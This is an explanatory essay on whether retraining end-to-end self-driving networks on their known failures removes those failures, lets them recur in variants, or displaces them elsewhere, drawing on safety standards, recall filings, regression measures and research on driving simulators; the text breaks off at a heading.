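# Does fixing known failures in end-to-end driving networks remove them or shift them to rarer situations?

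## End-to-end driving policies and what counts as a bug in one

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that turns the readings of a car's cameras and other sensors into a planned path, or directly into steering and acceleration, with few or no hand-written steps between. Companies now run such networks, or systems built partly from them, in customers' cars and in robotaxis. Engineers improve a policy mainly by retraining it on new data. When it fails in a way they recognise, they gather or generate examples of the failure, retrain the network on them and release the new version. This may remove the failure, but the failure may also survive in variants that the examples didn't include, or the retraining may cause a new failure elsewhere. It is hard to tell which of these happened, partly because the network contains no faulty line of code that an engineer could identify as the bug.

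### From sensor data to a driving path

Developers of self-driving cars traditionally built a chain of modules, each passing its finished output to the next. A perception module detects objects and draws boxes round them, a prediction module estimates where those objects will go, and a planning module, often a large body of hand-written rules, chooses the car's path. In *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 270 papers on the alternative, end-to-end systems, which they define as fully differentiable programs that take in raw sensor data and output a plan or low-level control actions. "Differentiable" means that engineers can compute how a small change in any weight of the network would change the error in the final driving plan, and can then adjust all the weights together to reduce that error.

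Chen and colleagues trace the end-to-end approach to ALVINN, a 1988 system in which a simple network produced steering commands from camera and laser range finder data. An end-to-end system can still have recognisable perception and prediction parts, as several leading research systems do. In these systems, learned features pass between the parts, and engineers optimise the whole system for the quality of the plan.

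The argument for giving up separate modules is that information gets lost between them. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2026), described a car that meets a puddle. One rule would keep the car out of the oncoming lane, and another would steer it round the puddle. The right choice depends on whether another car is coming, and on whether the cameras could see that car if it were. Elluswamy concludes that the decision has to come from the whole scene at once. But faults are harder to find without modules. Tesla used to build them, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Elluswamy as saying that the old approach was "so much easier to debug".

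Training usually begins with imitation learning, in which the network learns to copy the recorded actions of a human driver or an expert program. In the plainest form, behaviour cloning, engineers take a dataset of pairs $(s, a)$, where $s$ is the situation that the sensors recorded and $a$ is what the expert did in it, and look for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\,\ell(\pi_\theta(s),\,a)\,\big].$$

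Here $\pi_\theta(s)$ is the network's output in situation $s$, and $\ell$ measures the distance between that output and the expert's action. Training therefore minimizes the average distance from human driving, with no separate terms for stop signs, pedestrians or right of way. A network trained this way stops at stop signs because the people in the recordings did, and only if it has learned to respond to the sign rather than to something that usually accompanies it, such as a slowing car in front. Researchers call that mistake causal confusion. Elluswamy counts it among the main difficulties of the method because the network must reduce roughly two billion input tokens to two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration, and can pick up spurious correlations in the process. Some developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes the network for the results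 of its actions. Tesla's release notes of June 2026, in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), list an upgrade to that stage.

Engineers can test the finished policy in two ways, and the difference matters for every claim that a failure is fixed. In open-loop testing, they feed the policy a recording and compare its output with what the human driver did. The policy's output does not change the recording. In closed-loop testing, the policy drives, on the road or in a simulator, and each action changes what it sees next, so small errors can carry it into positions that never occur in the recordings.

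In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) found that the policy with the smallest error on recorded driving did worst in simulation. At the company comma.ai, they trained one policy only on recorded human driving and two others on-policy, meaning on data from the states the policy itself reached while driving in a simulator. On 1,500 recorded segments kept out of training, the policy trained on recordings had an error of 0.361, against 0.369 and 0.394 for the other two. They then had all three drive in a different simulator from slightly wrong starting positions. The policy trained on recordings returned to a sensible place in the lane in 5 of 24 tests, while the other two did so in all 24.

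Newer systems still show a gap between scores on recordings and scores in driving. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own policy with AutoVLA, a planner that combines vision, language and action in one model. AutoVLA scored slightly higher on the open-loop benchmark NAVSIM, 89.5 to 88.5. But when the policies drove in 433 reconstructed street scenes, AutoVLA's mean score was 0.185 out of 1, and the other policy's was 0.907. Some of that difference comes from preparation, since Gao and colleagues had trained their policy in other scenes from the same collection and used the 433 scenes to choose among its versions, while they ran AutoVLA as released.

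### How far the deployed systems are end-to-end

Openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software, is end-to-end in steering and optionally in speed. Goff and colleagues describe a network that maps camera images to a desired path curvature without lane-line rules, while a classical adaptive cruise control keeps the distance to the car in front. In Experimental mode, the network also sets the speed. The company's release notes for *openpilot 0.11* still mention a fallback that relies on explicitly detecting the lead car, and the *openpilot 0.10* notes describe a plan to bring end-to-end speed control into the default mode with version 1.0. Gao and colleagues, who built their policy on openpilot's production model, note that that model keeps its lane and follows traffic but cannot turn at intersections. When they removed the hand-written rule that limits speed behind a lead car,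 the number of scenes ending in an at-fault front collision rose from about 15 to 76 of 433.

Tesla goes further with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which Elluswamy describes as a single network that takes in video from eight cameras, sound, navigation instructions and the car's own motion, and outputs the next steering and acceleration command. FSD is a Level 2 system on the scale of the engineering body SAE, so a human driver must watch the road and step in when necessary. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dashboard that supports its application for approval in Europe, also describes the core of FSD as a network that learns to imitate good human driving. It is less clear how much other code surrounds that core.

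Waymo, which runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, uses a hybrid system. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) explains that engineers can send the training signal back through the whole model, as in an end-to-end network. But the model also produces explicit objects, road elements and attributes, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed path. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) calls this checking layer non-negotiable for driverless operation at scale. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios points out that Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion. When a Waymo car stops making some mistake, retraining may have fixed the model, or the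 checking layer may now catch the mistake. Waymo's successes and failures are therefore only indirect evidence about end-to-end policies.

### Four tests for a bug

In ordinary software a bug is a departure from the specification, and the safety standards for cars began from the same idea. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace it through ISO 26262, the international standard on functional safety in road vehicles, which defines malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or unintended behaviour with respect to the design intent. They point out the implicit assumption that a system which carries out its design intent perfectly will be safe. This test is hard to apply to an end-to-end policy because nobody can write down its design intent in full. "Drive like a good human" is too vague to check. The loss function is precise, but a network can do very well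 on it and still drive badly, as comma.ai's copying policy did.

A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers unreasonable risk that can arise even when nothing is broken. It attributes this risk to "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or shortfalls in the system's performance. Koopman and Widen explain that such an insufficiency produces hazardous behaviour in a specific circumstance, called the triggering condition. One of the incidents they collect fits this description. A robotaxi following an articulated bus tracked the front half, ignored the back half and drove into it. The bus was the triggering condition, and every component of the robotaxi may have worked as built.

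ISO 21448 also separates hazardous scenarios known to the developers from unknown ones, and covers the remaining risk from each in its own clause. Developers are meant to reduce the unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains. A test suite made of past failures covers only the known ones.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, acts when it finds a breach of a safety standard or a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Koopman and Widen write that, in practice, NHTSA treats a specific behaviour, design fault or other issue as a defect if it can connect the issue with a pattern of losses, such as crashes. A recall is the manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy, which for driving software is often an update.

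The remaining test is whether the car does worse than human drivers. Koopman and Widen name it as the main criterion in Waymo's public case for its safety. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers have in the same areas, over more than 220 million driverless miles. Tesla's figures are harder to interpret. On its dashboard, the rate of major collisions with FSD is 40 to 69% below that of manually driven Teslas with active safety features. But the company acknowledges that it could not control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the scene, and the supervising driver's corrections also lower the FSD rate. Even a well-controlled comparison measures only the safety of the whole car, and a car can be far safer than a human driver and still have a repeatable fault. According to Koopman and Widen, NHTSA has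 not historically weighed the whole car's net risk when deciding on defects.

A rolling stop can count as a bug under one of these tests but not another. From a 2020 software version until February 2022, Tesla offered an option that let cars cross an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. The conditions, listed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*, included good visibility, no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and a speed limit of 30 mph or less on every road into the intersection. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said there were "no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). The software did what Tesla had specified, and many human drivers do the same. Tesla nonetheless told owners in its *Important Safety Recall* that a safety defect existed, and announced in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* that an update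 would disable the function. In the terms of ISO 21448, the specification itself was insufficient.

Tesla's programmers designed that rolling stop deliberately. A policy that learned it from recordings of human drivers would behave the same way, but without the list of conditions or a function to switch off. Whether the behaviour failed the specification test would be unclear, since the policy was specified to copy people. Under the legal test, it would presumably still be a defect, as it was in 2022.

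Speed limits raise the same difficulty today. Tesla has asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the detected limit to match surrounding traffic, which it describes as appropriate driving. Tesla reports that, in 708 European samples where the system exceeded the limit, it stayed at or below the median speed of surrounding cars in 98% of the high-speed cases. Whether this counts as a bug depends on whether the system is required to obey the posted limit or to keep pace with traffic.

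A wrong label is closer to a faulty line of code. If a recorded driver runs a red light and the clip goes into the training set as good driving, an engineer can find the clip and delete it. But a wrong label is a cause of failures, not a failure itself. One bad clip among millions may leave the network's behaviour unchanged, in which case there is no ground for complaint under ISO 21448, no pattern for NHTSA to investigate and no effect on crash statistics. A policy can also fail badly when every label in its training set is right, because the set lacks the situation the policy has encountered.

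A failure that has occurred once in several million miles of a fleet's driving barely changes the crash rate. NHTSA would normally look for a pattern, which one event can hardly establish. Under ISO 21448, a single event counts because the developers now know of a scenario in which the car responds dangerously. Koopman and Widen lean towards the stricter view. They describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the person, then pulled over, dragging the person along. The company tried to portray this as an unforeseeable freak event, but Koopman and Widen call it highly problematic for a vehicle to move off without first locating someone it has just hit.

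The percentage of vehicles that a recall filing lists as defective doesn't show how often the defect causes a failure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which concerns robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses, Waymo estimated that 100% of 3,067 units had the defect, although it had linked only 12 traffic citations to the behaviour. All the cars ran the affected software, so all of them were liable to fail in the same circumstances.

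The notion in ISO 21448 is the most useful of the four for judging a fix, because engineers can recreate a triggering condition and test it again. It leads to the idea of a failure mode, which is a class of situations in which the system breaks the same requirement in a similar way. The requirement has to come from outside the training data, for example from a traffic law or a minimum distance to pedestrians. Otherwise, a habit copied faithfully from careless drivers could never count as a failure.

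### What a fix does to the total risk

A failure mode can vanish while the car as a whole becomes no safer. ISO 26262 defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For a driving policy it helps to split the probability in two: how often a situation comes up, and how likely the policy is to fail in it. The total risk is then a sum over situations $s$,

$$R = \sum_s f(s)\,p(s)\,h(s),$$

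where $f(s)$ is the number of times per million miles that the car meets situation $s$, $p(s)$ is the probability that it fails there, and $h(s)$ is the average harm when it does.

A targeted data fix, meaning retraining on examples chosen or generated because the system failed on something like them, aims to lower $p$ in a few situations. But the same weights serve every situation, so $p$ may change anywhere. Call the cases that the new data cover $T$, their neighbours in the same failure mode $N$, and everything else $E$. If the driving itself stays the same, the change in risk is

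$$\Delta R = \sum_{s\in T} f\,h\,\Delta p \;+\; \sum_{s\in N} f\,h\,\Delta p \;+\; \sum_{s\in E} f\,h\,\Delta p.$$

In a hypothetical example, a car sometimes fails to stop for stationary vehicles in its lane. Per million miles, it encounters a stalled car in daylight 1,000 times and fails 0.2% of the time, or twice. It encounters an overturned truck at night 10 times and fails 10% of the time, or once. In its 100,000 other encounters, it fails 0.001% of the time, or once. Every failure is assumed to do the same harm. Engineers then retrain the network on stalled cars in daylight.

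| Failures per million miles | Stalled cars, day (targeted) | Overturned trucks, night (neighbours) | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| After: removal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After: recurrence | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After: displacement | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Removal means that the failure also disappears from neighbouring cases and nothing else gets worse. Recurrence means that the same failure mode returns in a variant the fix did not cover, here the trucks. Displacement means that the fix itself causes a new failure. For example, the retrained car might now brake for shadows and for vehicles parked safely at the kerb, and the cars behind might run into it. In the table, those new crashes cancel the whole gain.

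The selection effect has no row of its own because it doesn't change the remaining failures. Before the fix, overturned trucks at night accounted for a quarter of all failures. In the recurrence row they account for half, though the car handles them as it did before and the total risk has halved. Engineers tend to find and fix common failures first, so the remaining ones would be rare even if every fix had worked perfectly. Someone who reads the incident reports of successive versions will see increasingly strange failures and may conclude that the fixes are shifting failures to rarer situations.

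The complaint that fixes only shift failures to rarer situations can therefore refer to recurrence, displacement or the selection effect, and evidence for one of these is at most weak evidence for the others.

To find recurrence, engineers need held-out scenarios, which are test situations they used neither for training nor for choosing fixes. Replaying the original incident is not enough. Elluswamy showed a replay of an incident in which an older network had driven too close to a pedestrian walking a dog until the human driver intervened. In the regenerated scene, the newer network gave the pedestrian more room, which is encouraging for $T$. Tesla can also change the motion of other road users in a clip, which begins to test $N$. However, the conclusion depends heavily on how engineers define the failure mode. If they had defined it as missing stalled cars in daylight, they would read the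 recurrence row as a removal, so they need to settle the definition before the test.

To test for displacement, engineers have to compare the old and new versions in situations unrelated to the fix. They look for regressions, which are situations that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. A regression alone does not prove displacement, since another change in the same release may have caused it. Tesla's June 2026 release, for example, changed the reinforcement learning stage, the vision encoder and the software that runs the network all at once. To attribute a new failure to one fix, engineers would have to train the network twice, once with the data for that fix and once without, and keep everything else the same. Researchers can do this in simulation, but it isn't possible for outsiders who can only observe a commercial fleet.

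The relevant measure for the selection effect is whether failures per million miles, weighted by harm, fall from version to version. Part of that total comes from kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. This part is large if the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very many rare kinds of event together make up a large share. The versions also have to be compared on similar driving, because moving a fleet from quiet suburbs to freeways changes $f(s)$, which can change the kind and number of failures even if the network stays the same.

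## How retraining a network differs from patching code

An engineer who patches ordinary code can usually identify everything the patch changed. Suppose a hand-written planner drives past stopped school buses because one of its rules lets the car pass any stationary vehicle when the next lane is clear. The engineer reproduces the failure, traces it to that rule and adds an exception for buses with flashing lights. A colleague reviews the change, which may be three lines long. They run the existing tests and a new one that recreates the school bus failure, then release the patch. If it causes problems, they can remove it and restore the old behaviour exactly.

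Code patches go wrong too, often because a distant part of the program depended on the old behaviour. But the engineer can look up which parts call the changed rule, and an exception for flashing lights is never triggered by a parked lorry without them. Traditional regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests to check that a change has broken nothing, relies on changes having such limited effects. According to the review *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), this assumption does not hold for autonomous systems.

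### The steps of a data fix

When an end-to-end policy mishandles a school bus, it has no school-bus rule that engineers could find and edit. They start with a record of the failure from a crash, a driver's intervention or a simulation. One clip is too little to train on, so they search the fleet's recordings for similar cases or generate some. To decide which cases are similar, they have to judge what caused the failure. It could have been the flashing lights, the size of the bus or the low sun behind it, and each answer leads to a different set of clips.

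Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, automated this search. They scored every training clip by how badly the policy's plan turned out, how large its perception errors were and how uncertain it was, then kept the hardest 1%. Further training on those clips raised the policy's score on the NAVSIM benchmark from 87.0 to 91.6 out of 100. Training on the hardest 10% instead raised it only to 90.9, and they suggest this was because the milder cases made it less clear what needed fixing.

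Next, engineers label the new clips. A recording of the failure contains the wrong action, so they have to supply the right one, for instance from clips in which human drivers stopped. They also decide how much weight to give the new clips. A thousand clips among a hundred million hardly change the average loss, so engineers may show them to the network more often or multiply their loss. If the weight is too low, the failure remains, but if it is too high, the car may begin to stop for anything that resembles a bus. Engineers then retrain the network, either from its current parameters or from scratch, test the new version and release it.

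Retraining weakens review more than any other step. A colleague can inspect the new clips and their labels, but the change to the policy is a long list of slightly different numbers, and nobody can tell from it what the car will now do beside a parked lorry. Even PlanTF, a small research planner that Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) retrained in *ContinualDrive*, has about two million weights, and full retraining can alter all of them. Engineers can go back to the old weights, but they then lose every other improvement in the release.

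### How one correction reaches other situations

A policy with two weights can show the problem. Suppose a car brakes if $w\cdot x > 0$, where $x$ has two features: how brightly a flashing light appears, from 0 to 1, and whether a large vehicle is ahead. The weights are $w = (0.4, -0.6)$. A school bus with its lights flashing has features $(1,1)$ and scores $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, so the car passes it when it should brake. The car also passes a parked lorry, which has features $(0,1)$ and scores $-0.6$, but in that case passing is correct.

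Engineers now train the model on the bus example. A simple learning rule adds a multiple of the bus's features to the weights, here $0.7 \times (1,1)$, which gives $w = (1.1, 0.1)$. The bus scores 1.2 and the car stops. But the lorry now scores 0.1 and the car brakes for it needlessly, because the correction raised the weight on "large vehicle", a feature the lorry shares with the bus.

If the lorry is also in the training data, the same rule corrects the new mistake by subtracting $0.7 \times (0,1)$. The weights become $(1.1, -0.6)$, and the policy gets both vehicles right. The training data still lacks some buses, such as one whose lights look faint in bright sun, with features $(0.5, 1)$.

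| Training examples used | Weights | School bus | Bus with faint lights | Parked lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (old version) | (0.4, −0.6) | −0.2, wrong | −0.4, wrong | −0.6, right |
| Bus | (1.1, 0.1) | 1.2, right | 0.65, right | 0.1, wrong |
| Bus and lorry | (1.1, −0.6) | 0.5, right | −0.05, wrong | −0.6, right |

Training on the bus alone also fixed the faint-light bus, which was not in the training data, but it made the network fail on lorries. Adding the lorry to the training data fixed that failure but brought back the original one for the faint-light bus. The policy was always capable of handling all three vehicles, since weights of $(1.45, -0.6)$ get them all right, but the training data did not require it to. The same learning rule reaches those weights if the faint-light bus is added to the training data too.

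Adding $0.7x$ to the weights changes the score of any other situation $x'$ by $0.7\,(x\cdot x')$. The score stays put only if the two situations have no features in common. For a real network, the counterpart of this product is the influence function, which statisticians devised to estimate how far a single data point moves a fitted model. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples, and let $\ell(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$, a situation together with its correct action. If engineers add $z$ to the data and retrain, the loss on another example $z'$ changes by approximately

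$$\Delta\ell(z') \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(z',\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$ is the direction of weight change that increases the loss on $z$ fastest, and training on $z$ moves the weights roughly the opposite way. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, measures how strongly the existing data constrain the weights in each direction, so multiplying by $H^{-1}$ makes the movement larger where the constraint is weak. The effect on the other example, $z'$, is this movement multiplied by $\nabla\ell(z',\hat\theta)$, which measures how sensitive the loss on $z'$ is to changes in the weights.

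The loss on $z'$ falls if the two gradients point in similar directions, which means the fix generalises, and rises if they point in opposing directions, which means the fix interferes. Generalisation and interference are the same term with different signs. The faint-light bus and the lorry both overlap with the original bus, and the overlap helps with one and harms the other only because the correct action differs. An update with no overlap would not affect the lorry case, but it would only memorise the answer to one scene and would not help with the next bus.

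The formula also accounts for the lorry data, because additional lorries change $H$ in a way that makes the weight on "large vehicle" harder to raise. But the approximation assumes a small change near a minimum of the loss, and adding many thousands of clips with a long retraining run can change the network much more than that. Problems like the one with lorries are also harder to predict in a deep network. The features in the toy example have names, but a deep network learns its own, and engineers usually find out by testing which situations share them.

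Sculley and colleagues at Google called this general effect "changing anything changes everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They applied the phrase to the choice of training data and learning settings as well as to a model's inputs. The phrase exaggerates, since many outputs move too little to matter. The change in the lorry's score would have been harmless if the score had started at −2. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) makes the same point about image classifiers, where updates typically break answers near a decision boundary. For a driving policy, the worrying cases are those where the car was only just doing the right thing.

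### Regressions between model versions

The usual measure of this damage, the negative flip rate, comes from image recognition. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) defined it in *Positive-Congruent Training* as the share of all test examples that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. They trained the same network on the same images in two separate runs. The error rates were almost identical, 30.24% and 30.29%, but the negative flip rate between the runs was 6.44%. Neither run was an attempt to fix anything, so this is roughly the disturbance that retraining alone can cause.

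Training on more data can lower a network's error rate and still cause negative flips, where the new network gets wrong what the old one got right. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of training images, the error rate fell from 28.58% to 23.65%, but 3.98% of test images went from right to wrong. About 8.9% must therefore have gone from wrong to right, so the update introduced about four new errors for every nine it corrected. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) also reports a high negative flip rate when developers retrain on old and new data together, so keeping the old examples does not guarantee that the network will still get them right. Starting from the old weights, which Yan and colleagues also tried, does not guarantee this either.

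A partial remedy is to penalise the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, with a heavier penalty on examples the old model got right. Between two runs on the same data, this cut the flips from 6.44% to 2.35% with almost no increase in the error rate. In the experiment with doubled data, it cut them only from 3.98% to 2.85%, and the new model's error rate rose by about a percentage point. At least with this method, preserving old behaviour limits how much the new model learns from the new data.

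Recent language models show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of open-weight models. In five updates within a model family, the new version failed 25 to 29% of the questions that the old one had answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, although average accuracy rose in four of the five. These percentages are higher than Yan's partly because Sheng and Lu divide by the old model's correct answers only. The old models were also right on well under half of the questions, so some of the lost answers were presumably lucky guesses. Their attempt to predict the losses is more relevant to driving. Low confidence was a good warning sign on multiple-choice questions but a poor one on harder mathematics and on code. No other signal worked everywhere, so engineers would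 have had no dependable way to list the fragile cases before an update.

*ContinualDrive* comes closest to measuring the problem in driving, though its planners receive lists of detected objects instead of camera images. Li and colleagues updated a trained planner on seven groups of real driving scenarios, one group after another. They then tested the original and final versions in the same 56 simulated 20-second scenes. To pass, the car had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the road, drive in the right direction and make some progress.

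The original PlanTF passed 32 of the 56 scenes. Li and colleagues updated it in 12 series, varying the training method, the random seed and the order of the groups. Across these series, they counted 146 passes that became failures (38% of the old passes) and 56 failures that became passes (19% of the old failures). They ran 12 more series with a second, stronger planner, and none of the 24 series measurably improved on the original in closed-loop driving.

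These numbers don't show that targeted fixes fail, because Li and colleagues grouped the new data by scenario type rather than selecting cases the planner had failed on. Two series with the same method but different random seeds also ended up disagreeing on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenes. A good part of the damage may therefore come from retraining itself, which changes the results in some scenes whatever the new data. Average scores hide these changes. In one set of runs, a single PlanTF update changed the result in 26 to 29% of the scenes outside the group it was training on, but the overall pass rate for those scenes fell by at most 6 percentage points.

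The worst interference came from the group labelled "stationary", the last in the series. Li and colleagues froze the original weights of the second planner, Diffusion Planner, and trained only small added modules, called adapters. The planner's driving score fell from an initial 0.823 out of 1 to 0.318 after the stationary group. When they moved that group to the start and then to the middle of the series, it added 8 to 10 metres each time to the average error of the planned paths in the other groups. Researchers call such a collapse catastrophic forgetting. Freezing the original weights did not prevent it, because the adapters changed the output in every situation.

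Replay, mixing stored examples from earlier groups into the new training, largely prevented the collapse. With 512 examples from each earlier group, the planner finished at 0.828. Like adding the lorry to the data, replay can protect only what somebody stored. When the stationary group came first, there were no stored examples yet, and the planner collapsed. On a larger set of 630 scenes, the planner with replay scored 0.820, against 0.851 for the original, so replay prevented the collapse but did not make the updates worthwhile.

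Forgetting also occurs in policies that drive from camera images. *MindDrive* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to such a policy in simulation. It reports that too many rounds of training cut the success rate from 55.09% to 45.12%, and attributes the drop to forgetting. Some newer policies build on vision-language models, which are first trained on general images and text. According to *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026), fine-tuning these models for driving erodes the broad knowledge that developers chose them for.

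### What regression suites can and cannot catch

Developers' main defence is a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that they run on every new version. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends building one from core tasks and previously observed failures, freezing it, and rerunning it whenever the model or its surroundings change. A driving suite built this way would contain the recorded school-bus incident and plenty of ordinary traffic. It can catch the return of a recorded failure, and it can catch displacement if the newly broken situation is in the suite. If the suite had included a parked lorry, the engineers of the two-weight policy would have noticed the needless braking before release. They would still have released the third version believing the bus problem was gone unless the suite also included the faint-light bus.

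A test suite can miss a rare failure even when it includes the right scene. If a policy fails to stop for 0.2% of stalled cars, it has an 82% chance of passing 100 varied simulated encounters with one. Engineers would need to simulate about 1,500 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Comparing two versions is even harder. Li and colleagues calculate that their 56 scenes could reliably detect a change in the average driving score only if it was at least about 0.14 to 0.17, which is very large for a release.

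The suite also has to measure closed-loop driving. In 6 of the 12 PlanTF series, the final version predicted recorded human driving better than the original did, but all 12 final versions drove worse in closed-loop simulation. Approving releases by open-loop error would have let half of these regressions through. A suite of recorded scenes covers the states that the old version reached, but *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) notes that an updated policy reaches different states and may expose new mistakes there.

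One response is to search for new regressions instead of relying on a fixed list of recorded failures. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and Briand, 2025) presents a tool that varies simulated scenes to find those in which two versions of a driving system differ most in how they violate set requirements. The paper tests the tool on Interfuser, an end-to-end system, in the CARLA driving simulator. In a pilot on text classifiers, the testing tool *Alteron* (2026) made 27 comparisons between versions and flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Such tools can find failures that haven't been recorded, but only in situations that the simulator can produce and for requirements that somebody has written down.

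Outsiders rarely learn how many changes to data, training and rules went into a commercial release, such as Waymo's software change of August 2025, so they can seldom trace a regression to a particular change.

### Fixes beside the network

If shared weights cause the trouble, engineers can try to leave the network unchanged and add the fix outside it. *DeFIX* (Dagdanov, Eksen and colleagues, 2022) did this with a policy that had learned by imitation when to brake, while conventional controllers steered the car along a given route. On Town05, a map in the CARLA simulator, the policy kept getting stuck behind stopped vehicles. The rule-based autopilot it had copied got stuck there too, so imitating it further would not have helped.

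Dagdanov and colleagues picked one of these scenes at random, rebuilt it as a small training scenario, and used reinforcement learning to train a specialist policy on it. The specialist could brake, keep its lane, or change lanes in either direction. They then trained a separate classifier network to choose, based on the sensor readings, which of the two policies should drive at each moment. The procedure is meant to be repeated, with a new specialist for each new kind of failure.

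The combined system got past the stopped vehicle in all six such scenes on the map, although the specialist had trained on only one. Average route completion on the long routes rose from 75% to 90%. The fix generalised within this failure mode, but only modestly, since the team trained and tested on the same map and fixed only one kind of failure.

As long as the classifier selects the original policy, the car drives exactly as before, which retraining cannot guarantee. The risk is now that the classifier will switch to the specialist when it shouldn't, since the specialist completed only 5% of the long routes on its own. Dagdanov and colleagues also retrain the classifier from scratch whenever they add a specialist. As in a retrained driving network, the same weights handle every situation, so adding a tenth specialist could change when the first nine take over.

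Liu and colleagues built a similar arrangement into end-to-end networks. They froze the original policy, trained adapters on the hardest cases, and used an uncertainty test to choose at each moment whether the adapters or the original policy should plan. On the CARLA benchmark Bench2Drive, their best policy improved in four of five abilities, with emergency braking up from 83% to 90%, but its success at merging fell from 59% to 53%. They also applied the method to VAD, an older end-to-end policy that often got stuck. In hard overtaking scenes, its route completion rose from 54% to 84%, while its infraction score, where 1 means no violations, fell from 0.668 to 0.564. Some of that fall may be because a car that gets further has more chances to break a rule. In a second set of hard scenes, the infractions outweighed the extra distance, and the total driving score fell.

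A written rule is even more local. *FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) repairs Apollo, Baidu's modular driving system, with short rules in a special-purpose language. Each rule has a trigger, optional conditions, and settings that apply until an exit event. One example lowers the cruising speed to 30 km/h at a junction if the light is green and an obstacle is within 20 metres. FixDrive finds the moment in the driving log when the car broke a requirement and an earlier moment when it came close. It sends images of both to a version of GPT-4, which proposes rules. Engineers can read these rules and test them in simulation before using them.

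Sun and colleagues tested this on eight scenes in which Apollo reliably or usually failed. Depending on the scene, between 15% and 100% of the proposed repairs worked, and the ones they selected passed every run. They then applied all the repairs to 269 ordinary scenarios. Completed journeys rose from 244 to 253, accidents fell from 9 to 8, and Apollo still finished every scenario it had finished before. By that measure, the repairs caused no negative flips, a far better record than that of any retrained model above.

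The repairs affected more than the failures they targeted. One repair, made in response to a crash in which the car failed to yield at an intersection, increases following and yielding distances on any road whenever a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. With all the repairs active, the car also drove faster on average, and on one map its estimated energy use rose by a third. Engineers can at least trace such a side effect to a rule and narrow the rule's conditions, but they cannot do this with a weight in a neural network.

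Written rules cover only the situations they were written for. A rule for school buses works only if the perception module detects a bus with flashing lights, and a crossing guard with a stop sign needs another rule. FixDrive also depends on Apollo having settings such as a yielding distance. A network that maps images straight to a path has no such setting, so engineers would have to add a checking layer like Waymo's. With a heavy tail of rare situations, the list of rules would never be complete, and the rules would begin to interact with one another.

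An operator can also keep the car away from situations it handles badly, as Waymo has done with flooded roads and freeway work zones. The car then meets those situations less often, but it is just as likely to fail when it does.

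## The simulated car that stopped and would not start again

In the CARLA simulator, cars trained to drive by imitation sometimes stop at a red light and stay there after it turns green. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) called this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Other teams have since tried to fix it by changing the network's outputs, its inputs, the weight given to each recording in training, or the code around the network. Their results let us follow the same failure through several fixes.

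Codevilla's network received a camera image, the car's current speed and a navigation command such as "turn left", and it output steering, throttle and brake. By default it learned from 10 hours of driving out of a 100-hour collection. A program with access to the simulator's full state had produced the collection in a single town. Codevilla and colleagues tested the network on NoCrash, a benchmark they built with drives through empty streets, regular traffic and dense traffic, in the training town and in an unfamiliar one. A drive succeeded if the car reached its destination in time without a collision. They attributed a failure to inertia if the car stood still with no throttle for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out.

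### Why the network learned to stay stopped

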